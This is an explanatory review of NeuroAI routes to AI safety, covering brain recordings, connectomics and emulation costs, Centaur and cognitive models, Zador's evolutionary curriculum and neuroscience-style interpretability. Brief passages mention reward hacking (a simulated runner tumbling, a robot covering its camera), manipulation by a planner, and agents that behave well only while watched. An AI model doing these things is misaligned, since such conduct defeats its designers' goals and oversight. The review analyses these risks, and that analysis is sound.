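The project's stated goals are to understand the brain and improve the treatment of brain disorders, and they don't include AI safety. Daniel Yamins, one of the scientists involved, told Chan that the model might help researchers find where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Safety researchers could still use the data, for example to fine-tune AI models on how people direct their attention or recall what they have seen.

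Keeping control of capable AI isn't a main aim of the Enigma Project or the NIH's NeuroAI programme. Stanford University describes the Enigma Project's model as a general tool for understanding the brain. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on fMRI from more than 700 volunteers, with relatively little time on each, whereas Stanford plans to record a few subjects, with much more time on each. Meta presents the benefits as better treatment for neurological conditions and better AI. The data from these programmes may still help AI safety, but nobody designed them to find out what makes an agent safe.

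### Whether the data favour safe agents

Mineault and colleagues picture a large space of systems that could behave intelligently, only a small region of which is safe for people. Each constraint on a system shrinks the space. An embodied twin has to match recorded brain activity and control a body, and might also have to conform to a map of the brain's wiring or predict the effects of interventions. They hope that the systems meeting these constraints will lie mostly in the safe region, but acknowledge that this premise needs careful examination.

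Shrinking the space isn't enough, because the data have to rule out unsafe agents faster than safe ones. In terms of odds,

odds of safety after the data = odds before × P(fits | safe) / P(fits | unsafe)

where P(fits | safe) is the probability that a safe agent would match the data. Suppose 1 in 100 possible agents is safe. Data that eliminate 99.9% of all agents leave the proportion at 1 in 100 if they eliminate both kinds equally. If safe agents are ten times as likely to fit, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%.

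For recordings of movement, the ratio is probably close to 1. A rat that attacks its cage-mates walks and grooms much like one that doesn't. So the virtual rat's impressive resemblance to a real motor system is almost no evidence of what a more capable agent built the same way would try to do.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya make a related claim that is much easier to defend. They compare biological constraints to the knowledge that vases are usually symmetrical, which lets someone reconstruct a whole vase from part of its outline. Knowing an animal's skeleton and wiring similarly helps researchers infer muscle forces and neural activity that they couldn't measure. These constraints bring a model closer to the real animal, but they don't show whether that animal, or a faster or more powerful version of it, would be safe.

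The assumption is more plausible for robustness than for goals. Mineault and colleagues cite several groups whose models generalised better when trained on more varied data or constrained to match a wiring map. The bowl experiment also suggests that habits learned from real animals can carry over to a new task. A robot that falls over less, or keeps to familiar movements in an unfamiliar place, is safer in the ordinary sense, but also more capable.

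Testing whether brain data add anything here would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train two copies of the virtual rat, one on movements alone and one on movements and neural activity, then put both in surroundings absent from the training data and compare how they fail. If the copies did equally well, recording movements with cameras would be enough for this purpose.

Studying goals would require different recordings. The data most likely to distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones would come from situations where an individual could gain by harming another, such as a strong animal that finds a weaker one with food, or a person who could cheat without anyone noticing. The roadmap asks for recordings of several animals interacting, but so far most of the large datasets come from animals and people on their own, watching a screen or listening to a story.

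## Connectomes and whole brain emulation

Mineault and colleagues also assess whole brain emulation, a more literal way to copy a brain than the embodied digital twin. Researchers would map the brain's connectome, add what biologists know about each type of neuron, and run the resulting model on a computer. A sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain should have human abilities and, proponents hope, human motives.

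Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Amaranth roadmap, distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or find nothing. For safety, the hope is that an emulation would also keep the writer's good conduct in situations that no diary covers.

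### Bostrom's three reasons

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think emulation would be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three.

The first is mutual understanding. People have a lot of experience with other people, so they could use ordinary empathy to predict what an emulation would do, and the emulation could predict them the same way. Mineault and colleagues reply that this may fail if the emulation runs much faster than a person, because nobody has experience with a mind that fast. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through a year in under nine hours.

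Bostrom's second reason is that an emulation would inherit human values. But it could also inherit aggression and a desire for power, and choosing an admirable person to copy would still require deciding who is admirable. At a workshop on emulation in May 2024, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that emulations should start with the values of biological humans, but that selection could then change them. For example, if emulations can copy themselves, those most eager to do so will become more common.

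The third reason is a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual move from human-level AI to something far more capable. Emulation needs huge investments in scanning equipment, so people should be able to see it coming and prepare. Mineault and colleagues answer that rough simulations might speed up work on better ones. Their cost estimates also give reason for doubt, because such uncertain costs make it hard to forecast when emulation will arrive. Their figures for mapping a human brain differ by a factor of at least 20,000, depending on whether one labelling technique works.

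Mineault and colleagues add that emulation only has to be safer than other routes to AGI, not completely safe. That is a fair standard, and a faithful copy of a decent person seems less alarming than a powerful system with unknown goals. But the argument only works if the copy is faithful, and that depends mainly on data.

### From a brain to a wiring map

The best example of how to collect the data is MICrONS, the project that supplied the mouse for one of the digital twins of visual cortex. In 1979, Francis Crick used the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to producing it. The full process, from tissue to simulation, has seven steps:

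1. Slice the preserved tissue. The MICrONS team cut almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it before it lost several slices in a row.
2. Image the slices. Parts of a synapse are only 20 to 30 nanometres across, too small for an ordinary light microscope. Five electron microscopes ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of data.
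3. Align the images into a three-dimensional volume, correcting for folds and damage.
4. Trace each neuron through the volume with machine learning, and detect the synapses.
5. Proofread the tracing. The software can split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one, and people have to find and fix these errors.
6. Add the electrical and chemical properties of the cells, which the images mostly don't show.
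7. Simulate the resulting network and compare it with recordings from the animal.

Bae and colleagues' map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, but they proofread only a subset of the neurons. The raw tracing is not good enough to simulate, because it includes thousands of strong connections that don't exist in the mouse. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* examined more than 10,000 pairs of neurons that appeared to share four or more synapses and found that about 97% were merge errors.

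### What a whole brain would cost

Proofreading is also by far the largest expense. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Mineault and colleagues cite the same estimate as 300,000 to 1 million person-years of proofreading, or over 97% of the budget. The low end is consistent with the proofreading of the adult fruit fly brain, which took about 33 person-years. A mouse brain has roughly 10,000 times the volume, which gives 330,000 person-years. The dollar figures imply little more than $20,000 per person-year, so the project would cost considerably more if proofreaders earned American salaries.

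| Brain | Method | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Electron microscopes | $7 billion to $21 billion | People do the proofreading |
| Macaque | Electron microscopes | $1.5 trillion to $4.3 trillion | Cost rises with brain volume |
| Human | Electron microscopes | $20 trillion to $59 trillion | Cost rises with brain volume |
| Mouse | Barcodes and light microscopes | $7 million, after $10 million of equipment | Nobody needs to proofread |
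| Human | Barcodes and light microscopes | Under $1 billion | Imaging also becomes much cheaper |

The highest figure is about two years of US economic output. The lowest figure for a human brain depends on a series of hoped-for improvements. Mineault and colleagues suggest that better microscopes could make imaging about 20 times cheaper than in the $7 million estimate, which could bring the cost below $1 million per cubic centimetre. A human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so the total at $1 million per cubic centimetre would be $1.3 billion. To get the total below $1 billion, the price would have to be under about $770,000 per cubic centimetre.

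That is possible on their assumptions. A mouse brain is about half a cubic centimetre, so $7 million per mouse is $14 million per cubic centimetre. A 20-fold saving on the whole cost would bring the price to $700,000 per cubic centimetre and the total for a human brain to about $910 million. But the saving applies only to imaging, and the total excludes new equipment and assumes that the costs of tracing neurons and storing the images stay under control. A safer summary would be a few billion dollars if everything works.

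### Giving each neuron a barcode

The low cost estimates depend on each neuron carrying a label that identifies it. Andrew Payne's non-profit, E11 Bio, has developed a method called PRISM that uses proteins as labels. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary tracing to following a route on a black-and-white underground map, where it is hard to tell which line is which after a crossing. PRISM's labels distinguish neurons as colours distinguish the lines on the map.

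The team injects a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron picks up a random subset, and the proteins spread through the whole cell. They then embed slices of the brain in a gel that swells to five times its original size, which makes small details large enough to see with a light microscope. They stain, photograph and wash the tissue seven times to locate each protein. Software uses the protein combinations to tell neighbouring neurons apart and to reconnect pieces of the same neuron across gaps.

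With 18 proteins there are 262,143 possible barcodes, but the useful number is smaller because the average protein appeared in only about 20% of cells. If the proteins are independent, two cells match on any one of them with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability

0.68¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

In a brain of 70 million neurons, each neuron would therefore share its barcode with about 70,000 others. Tracing mainly requires telling apart neurons that run close together, so these barcodes may be good enough in most places. At the same 20% rate, it would take about 47 proteins to get below one match per neuron in the whole brain.

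In the pilot study, barcodes let software trace a neuron eight times as far without an error. The comparison was with a single-colour version of the same images, not with electron microscopy, and it covered only neurons that had taken up the markers. If proofreading costs fell by the same factor, proofreading a mouse connectome would cost roughly $0.9–2.6 billion instead of $7–21 billion, but the $7 million estimate depends on eliminating proofreading.

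The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres of hippocampus, about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year and map a whole mouse brain within five years. A 50,000-fold increase takes 4.7 years at that pace, so the schedule allows almost no delay.

### Software that proofreads

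Automated proofreading may be an alternative to barcodes. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes manual correction as the bottleneck both for larger maps and for comparing several related brains, which the proposal to map five small mammals would require. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) released 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A model trained on them matched human accuracy across several species.

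Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recent software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, imaging and proofreading together would cost roughly $400 million to $600 million, so the Wellcome estimate already looks too high. At the same cost per unit of volume, a human brain would still cost over $1 trillion.

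Storage is another obstacle. Imaging a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data, and Payne estimates that storing one mouse's raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. Teams would have to compress the data as they collect it. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (April 2026), Januszewski and Rieger described a way to improve tracing software with artificial neuron shapes, but wrote that reconstructing whole mammal brains "remains far out of reach".

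### What the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect wiring map would not be a working model. One of the simplest models of a neuron treats it as a leaky container of charge:

τ dV/dt = V_rest − V + Σ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ. Each spike sⱼ from a connected neuron j raises or lowers V by an amount that depends on the connection's strength wⱼ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

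The connectome shows which neurons are connected, and the size of a synapse roughly indicates its strength. It doesn't directly provide τ or the threshold. Standard electron microscope images also reveal little about which chemical a synapse releases, so researchers may have to infer whether wⱼ is positive or negative. The equation leaves out learning, which changes wⱼ over time, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can alter how whole circuits behave. It also leaves out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may matter for some mental functions.

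Mineault and colleagues propose measuring these properties in samples of each cell type, then using machine learning to assign them to every cell in the map. This is probably the only practical option, because nobody can measure every neuron in a mammal's brain. But the emulation would then have typical neurons of each type, and a particular person's kindness or caution might depend on how their neurons differ from the typical ones.

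The worm *C. elegans* shows how much a connectome can leave out. Researchers published the connectome of its 302 neurons in 1986, but signals travel through its nervous system differently than the wiring predicts, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. An essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website acknowledges sceptics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm, and replies that the field now has far better data and models than when the first big simulation projects began. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, since the worm should be the easiest case.

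Better recordings would help researchers fill in the missing values. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons. They expect maps of large brains long before comparable recordings, so they recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals first.

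Computing power is less of a problem for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of the largest current AI chips. But simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 realistic neurons takes about 500 processor-core hours. At that rate, one second of activity in a whole mouse brain would take at least 700,000.

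### The fly brain, and the fly that nobody uploaded

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal with a complete, proofread brain map. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of the whole fly brain from simple neurons like the one above. The model reproduced known features of the feeding and grooming circuits. Another group built a neural network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, trained it on a visual task, and found that many of its units responded like their real counterparts. The wiring alone evidently contains a lot of information about what a circuit does, but these results concern particular circuits and don't amount to an emulation of a fly's mind.

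In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems publicised a model of a fruit fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body that produced several behaviours. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

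Eon claimed less in its technical account. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the company had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. The system seemed to lack a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so something other than mapped wiring presumably turned the brain's output into leg movements. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, complained publicly that the company had ignored advice not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

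*The digital sphinx* illustrates the objection by connecting a model of a worm's brain to the body of a fly. It uses reinforcement learning to train an interface between the two until the fly body walks. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the trained interface must have supplied them. A realistic gait is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like the original.

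A stronger test would be to shuffle the connectome and see whether the behaviour gets worse, as researchers did with brain recordings in the fine-tuning experiments. Another would be to silence the same neurons in the simulation and in living flies and compare the effects. Safety claims about emulation will need such tests, because a human emulation that only talked like its original would be no better than the diary model.

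### Whether emulation could arrive in time

The May 2024 workshop brought about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to Berkeley to discuss whether neurotechnology could help make AGI safe. Naveen Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, summarises the discussions for the Foresight Institute, which ran the event. Participants compared four main approaches and gave what Rao calls ballpark estimates:

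- A high-fidelity human emulation, built from a connectome, would take about 10 years and $2 billion to $4 billion.
- A "lo-fi" emulation, trained on brain recordings and behaviour, would take four years and $20 million for a mouse, or seven years and $1 billion to $2 billion for a human.
- Brain–computer interfaces that help people keep up with AI would take more than five years and over $1 billion.
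- AI agents with prosocial traits modelled on people would take three years, with about $1 million for the initial work.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The group on high-fidelity emulation estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $30 million to $400 million. A human brain has about 2,600 times the volume, so emulating one for $4 billion or less requires the cost per cubic millimetre to fall at least 20-fold. In its own project plan, the lo-fi group allowed 20 years for a comprehensive human model, not seven.

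Later estimates are more cautious. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the longer report, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. It estimates that a mouse emulation would cost over $1 billion and a human emulation over $10 billion, with the human project a decade or more away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

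On those timelines, human emulation would almost certainly come too late to be an alternative route to the first AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers using emulations of trusted people to provide more human thinking during a critical period. They would have to arrive just as early to help. AI might speed up their development, as it already has proofreading, but an AI capable of solving the remaining problems would probably be powerful enough to need controlling first.

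### What partial results could do

Connectomics will produce partial results long before anyone emulates a person, and these results could make AI more capable without making it safer. Payne promotes a mouse connectome both as a route to safer AI and as a source of "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" that could learn continually and use less energy. Participants at the workshop listed faster development of unaligned AGI as a risk of research on brain-like AI.

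The risk is worse than an ordinary trade-off because someone might work out how the cortex learns before anyone understands the brain's drives, which is the order Steven Byrnes hopes to avoid. Bostrom's argument about inherited values would not apply in that case, because it covers only a complete and accurate copy. A whole-brain map makes it hard to study the drives first, because it includes the cortex and the hypothalamus together, and E11 Bio releases its methods and data openly.

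The added risk from a mouse connectome depends on whether AI developers need the help. It is probably small at present, because they have managed well without it so far and a learning algorithm would be hard to derive from a wiring diagram. But the same difficulty weakens the case for the benefits, since turning a wiring diagram into a safe reward function is at least as hard. A funder who wanted to favour safety could pay for proofreading and cell measurements in the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. Covering those two regions would also cost much less than finishing the whole brain.

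## Cognitive architectures and an evolutionary curriculum

Work on two of the roadmap's proposals could start without mapping a brain or recording its activity. One is to build AI around psychologists' theories of how people think, and the other is to train AI in stages that follow the evolution of animals.

### Three linked models of the mind

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how an intelligent system represents what it knows, updates it, reasons and decides what to do. Researchers have mostly built these by hand, over many years, for narrow tasks. Six of the roadmap's authors, from Basis, Yale and New York University, think AI can now do much of that work. In their part of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, they propose three models:

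- A behaviour model predicts what people will do in a given task.
- A cognitive model writes a readable program that explains the behaviour.
- An inference model runs such programs as a mind with limited time and energy would.

The programs would be probabilistic, which means they include chance. They can run forwards to generate behaviour or backwards to explain it. Suppose someone sees a colleague walk past a nearby café to a more distant one. A small program for this could have three lines:

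1. With probability 0.5, the colleague prefers the distant café.
2. With probability 0.1, the nearby café is closed.
3. The colleague goes to the distant café if they prefer it or if the nearby one is closed.

Running the program forwards sends the colleague to the distant café 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Inferring backwards from the observed walk gives a 91% probability that the colleague prefers the distant café (0.5 / 0.55). If the observer then learns that the nearby café was closed, the probability drops back to 50%, because the closure is enough to explain the walk.

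Exact calculation is easy here, but a situation with 20 yes-or-no unknowns has over a million combinations. According to the theory of resource rationality, minds make the best use of their limited computation. For instance, the observer might imagine a few explanations at random, in proportion to their probability, and go with the majority. Before learning about the closure, an observer who imagines one explanation guesses the preference correctly 83% of the time. Three explanations give 89%, five give 90%, and exact calculation gives 91%. If we subtract two percentage points for each explanation imagined, three explanations give the best score.

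A guess that looks careless can therefore be the best choice for a limited mind. Recognising this could help researchers tell people's mistakes from their preferences when they infer values from behaviour.

### What modules would add to safety

The six authors point out that building a safe system to order requires defining "safe" in terms a computer can execute. People behave sensibly in new situations partly because of inductive biases, built-in assumptions that guide learning, such as the expectation that a hidden object still exists. Attempts to write these assumptions down have worked only in small prototypes. The team would instead collect data on people's behaviour in tasks where humans do much better than AI, and let models learn the assumptions from that data.

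The resulting system would have separate modules for functions such as perception, working memory and decision-making, with defined connections between them. An engineer could test the module that infers preferences by giving it the café example and checking that the answer falls to 50% when the café is closed. They could also block the planning module from acting whenever that answer was too uncertain. Both would be much harder with a language model, whose knowledge is spread over billions of weights.

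Checking the parts separately doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe, though. A planner with an accurate model of someone's preferences could use it to manipulate them. The proposed programs would also be able to call large neural networks for probabilities that nobody can write down, such as how likely a person is to lie in a given situation. An engineer could read every line of such a program and still not know how the network produced the most important probability.

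### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt at the first of the three models. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned the open language model Llama on 160 psychology experiments, which they had rewritten as text. The data covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Marcelo Mattar, who co-wrote the roadmap, also worked on Centaur.

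Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people left out of the training data. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in a familiar experiment with a new cover story, and in logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not include.

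Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, is Centaur's most prominent critic. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything, because "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation".

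Researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they took the four tasks it predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", which a person would presumably have obeyed. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It apparently relied partly on patterns in people's earlier answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It did significantly better with the real instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them altogether.

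Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur has no mechanism to rule anything out. A theory of memory should rule out memories getting steadily easier to recall over time. A large network could learn that pattern as readily as the real one, so its success with the real pattern reveals little about how memory works.

For AI safety, this objection is more important than the digit test. A model that predicts people well in ordinary experiments could be useful for planning studies, but without the right mechanism there's little reason to trust it in untested situations. The roadmap mostly agrees, saying that a behaviour model alone doesn't explain the constraints that shape intelligence, so it calls for the cognitive model as well.

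Binz and colleagues give a small example of how the two could work together. People had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The team formalized this rule and looked for choices that Centaur, the black-box model, predicted correctly but the rule did not. In those cases people had trusted a more reliable expert over the majority. A revised rule, which took a weighted average of the two strategies, matched Centaur's accuracy and was still easy to interpret.

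### Programs that reproduce people's mistakes

Other groups have since made progress on the cognitive model. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write probabilistic programs for particular situations and compares the results with human reasoning.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines of the program. They kept each edited program only if running it produced exactly that wrong answer.

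This worked for 49% of the human errors and about half of the errors made by AI reasoning models. Many of the recovered programs were simplified versions of the correct one. For example, a person who should have picked the least common object might have picked the rightmost one, following a rule that happened to fit two of the three examples. People and models made similar kinds of mistakes, and models simplified less when they used more reasoning effort.

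This is progress towards readable explanations at scale, and researchers could use the method to diagnose errors in AI systems as well as in people. But the language model is given the answer it has to reproduce, so a match shows only that a nearby program produces the same answer, not that the person followed it. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for each error they could explain, and they note that the programs don't describe how anyone arrived at the rule.

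Data on people's reasoning, as well as their behaviour, may help researchers choose between rival explanations. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for models of how people make risky choices, with and without a record of the people thinking aloud. Including the record improved predictions and led to a structurally different model for 69.4% of participants. This casts doubt on the idea that behaviour on well-chosen tasks is enough to specify people's inductive biases. The roadmap lists people's reasoning as useful extra training data, but these results suggest it should be central to the plan.

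Basis has also built one of the benchmarks the plan calls for. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five AI models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal, then tested what they had learned. People scored higher in every world. They often reset a world and repeated similar actions, apparently to test an idea, while the models seldom did. The models also tended to keep using a rule after seeing evidence against it, which would be dangerous in an agent.

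The comparison favoured people, because the human score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. That would be a problem for the proposal, which relies on such gaps to find the inductive biases that AI lacks. None of these projects combines all three models, and the inference model seems to be the least developed.

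### Training AI in the order animals evolved

In the roadmap, Anthony Zador proposes copying the process that produced the brain. He compares current NeuroAI to aliens who take a car apart and copy every groove on the tyres, but make the tyres of steel because they don't know that tyres need to be elastic. The aliens might do better to study how early cars developed into modern ones.

Brains have been evolving for about 500 million years, and modern humans have existed for less than 0.2% of that time. Zador infers that abstract reasoning is a fairly easy addition to skills that all animals share, such as perceiving, moving and balancing competing needs. AI agents would therefore learn in roughly this order:

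1. Move around and respond to simple stimuli.
2. Combine several senses, such as vision and the sense of body position.
3. Deal with predators, prey and competitors.
4. Cooperate with others.
5. Use tools and change the environment.

Zador hopes an evolutionary curriculum will prevent "alien errors", which no person or animal would make. An image classifier may label a cow on a beach as a camel because camels usually appear on sand. Animal vision evolved to pick out predators and prey against any background, so it gives the background less weight. An agent that had to track moving objects before it learned any labels might do the same.

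There is also a mathematical argument. If finding a good design takes N yes-or-no choices and only the final result can be checked, a search may have to try 2^N combinations. With checkpoints that divide the search into k equal parts, the number falls to

k × 2^(N/k)

Splitting 20 two-way choices into five equal groups, and settling each group before moving to the next, reduces about a million combinations to 80. But modern training doesn't search blindly, and with perfect guidance at every choice, 20 steps would be enough. The saving also assumes that each checkpoint lies on the way to the right design. Evolution provides a rough list of tasks, but nobody knows whether an artificial network that has mastered one of them is any closer to a human-like mind.

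### The genomic bottleneck

Zador's agents would pass on their skills through a compressed "genome". Specifying every connection in the human cortex would take about 10^15 bits, roughly a million times what the human genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that it may be "a feature, not a bug", because it forces evolution to keep what is generally useful.

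Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial networks. The large one performs a task. The small one acts as its genome, taking short binary labels for any two neurons in the large network and calculating how strongly to connect them. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for a genome G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

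where E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Unlike in animals, whatever one generation learns goes straight into the genome.

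| Task | Compression | Performance before further training | Performance of an uncompressed network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained network's | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained network's | – |

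Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and pictures, so the small networks had captured most of the large networks' ability. But the picture network had only a better starting point and didn't learn faster afterwards. A genome trained on digits even slowed learning to recognise clothes.

The most interesting result for safety came from HalfCheetah, which rewards forward movement. Uncompressed networks often got the reward by tumbling or sliding along upside down, while compressed networks ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks also adapted faster, because they had no odd ways of moving to unlearn.

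That is encouraging, but it comes from a few training runs with one simple body. Compression favours simple solutions, and the simplest way to earn a reward is sometimes to cheat. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera, and that rule is short enough to fit easily in a genome.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the method to modular networks with memory. The compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks. This extends the compression method but doesn't test the curriculum. No one seems to have taken an agent through Zador's stages yet.

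### Whether AI could be domesticated

Zador expects agents raised this way to be easier to align with human values, and calls this "AI domestication". On this view, dogs can read human social cues because domestication could build on brain circuits for emotion and social life that are similar in dogs and people. An AI system that had gone through similar stages might have similar foundations.

Shared foundations are not enough to make a system safe. Wolves have nearly the same brain circuits as dogs, yet it took many generations of selection to make dogs safe to live with. Zebras are close relatives of horses, but nobody has managed to domesticate them. People also kept physical control over the animals they bred, which they might not have over a very capable machine.

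An evolutionary curriculum in which agents practise hunting, escaping and competing would probably also teach them to deceive and to fight over resources. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI had no reason to develop a drive for dominance because, unlike people, it would not be a product of natural selection. That argument is weaker for agents trained on an evolutionary curriculum.

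Zador could reply that designers would choose the tasks and rewards, so the agents wouldn't be competing to reproduce. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) similarly argues that planned selection need not favour selfish traits, but that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous. The reply is fair as long as the designers can tell a tame agent from one that behaves well only while they are watching.

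### Current models skipped the early stages

Language models are the most obvious evidence that AI doesn't need a curriculum. They learned to do advanced mathematics and write software without first learning to walk, hunt or cooperate. Zador warned that going straight to abstract reasoning risked repeating the failures of early symbolic AI. That warning looks wrong as a prediction about capability. Zador partly accepts this, and told The Transmitter in 2024 that transformers, the networks behind language models, are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of NeuroAI.

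Language models had a shortcut because they learned from text written by people who had already been through those stages. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human progress sped up enormously once culture got around the limit on what one generation could pass to the next. On that account, the limit was mainly an obstacle, and there is little reason to recreate it in an AI system whose weights can all be copied.

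The proposal makes more sense for robots, which still struggle with physical tasks that animals find easy. The safety argument could also hold even if the capability argument fails, because a system can reason very well and still make errors unlike those humans make. But developers would be reluctant to start again from simulated worms when they already have models that work. They might accept some of the stages as extra training or as tests.

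Zador proposes comparing agents trained on the curriculum with agents trained directly on the final tasks. Adding a third group that gets the same tasks and computing power as the first, but in random order, would be useful. If that group made just as few alien errors, the benefit would come from the variety of tasks, and developers could get it without following evolution.

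## Interpretability methods borrowed from neuroscience

In the roadmap's remaining proposal, Mineault and colleagues suggest studying the inside of AI models with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. This work can start with existing models, and its main benefit would be to assurance. A researcher who can see how a model arrives at a false answer may be able to tell whether the cause was ignorance or deception, which is hard from the answer alone. They may also find a dangerous tendency that no tester thought to look for.

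### How the methods correspond

| Question | In a brain | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does this unit respond to? | Tuning curves: vary one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plot the firing rate | Feature visualisation: adjust an image until it excites the unit as much as possible |
| Is this part necessary? | Lesions: damage or silence some neurons | Ablation: set some units' activity to zero |
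| What does this activity cause? | Stimulation: activate neurons with current or light | Activation steering: add a chosen pattern to the activity |
| Can a few elements describe the activity? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |
| What do many units represent together? | Population analysis: study the joint activity of many neurons | Representation engineering: find and change the patterns that stand for a concept |

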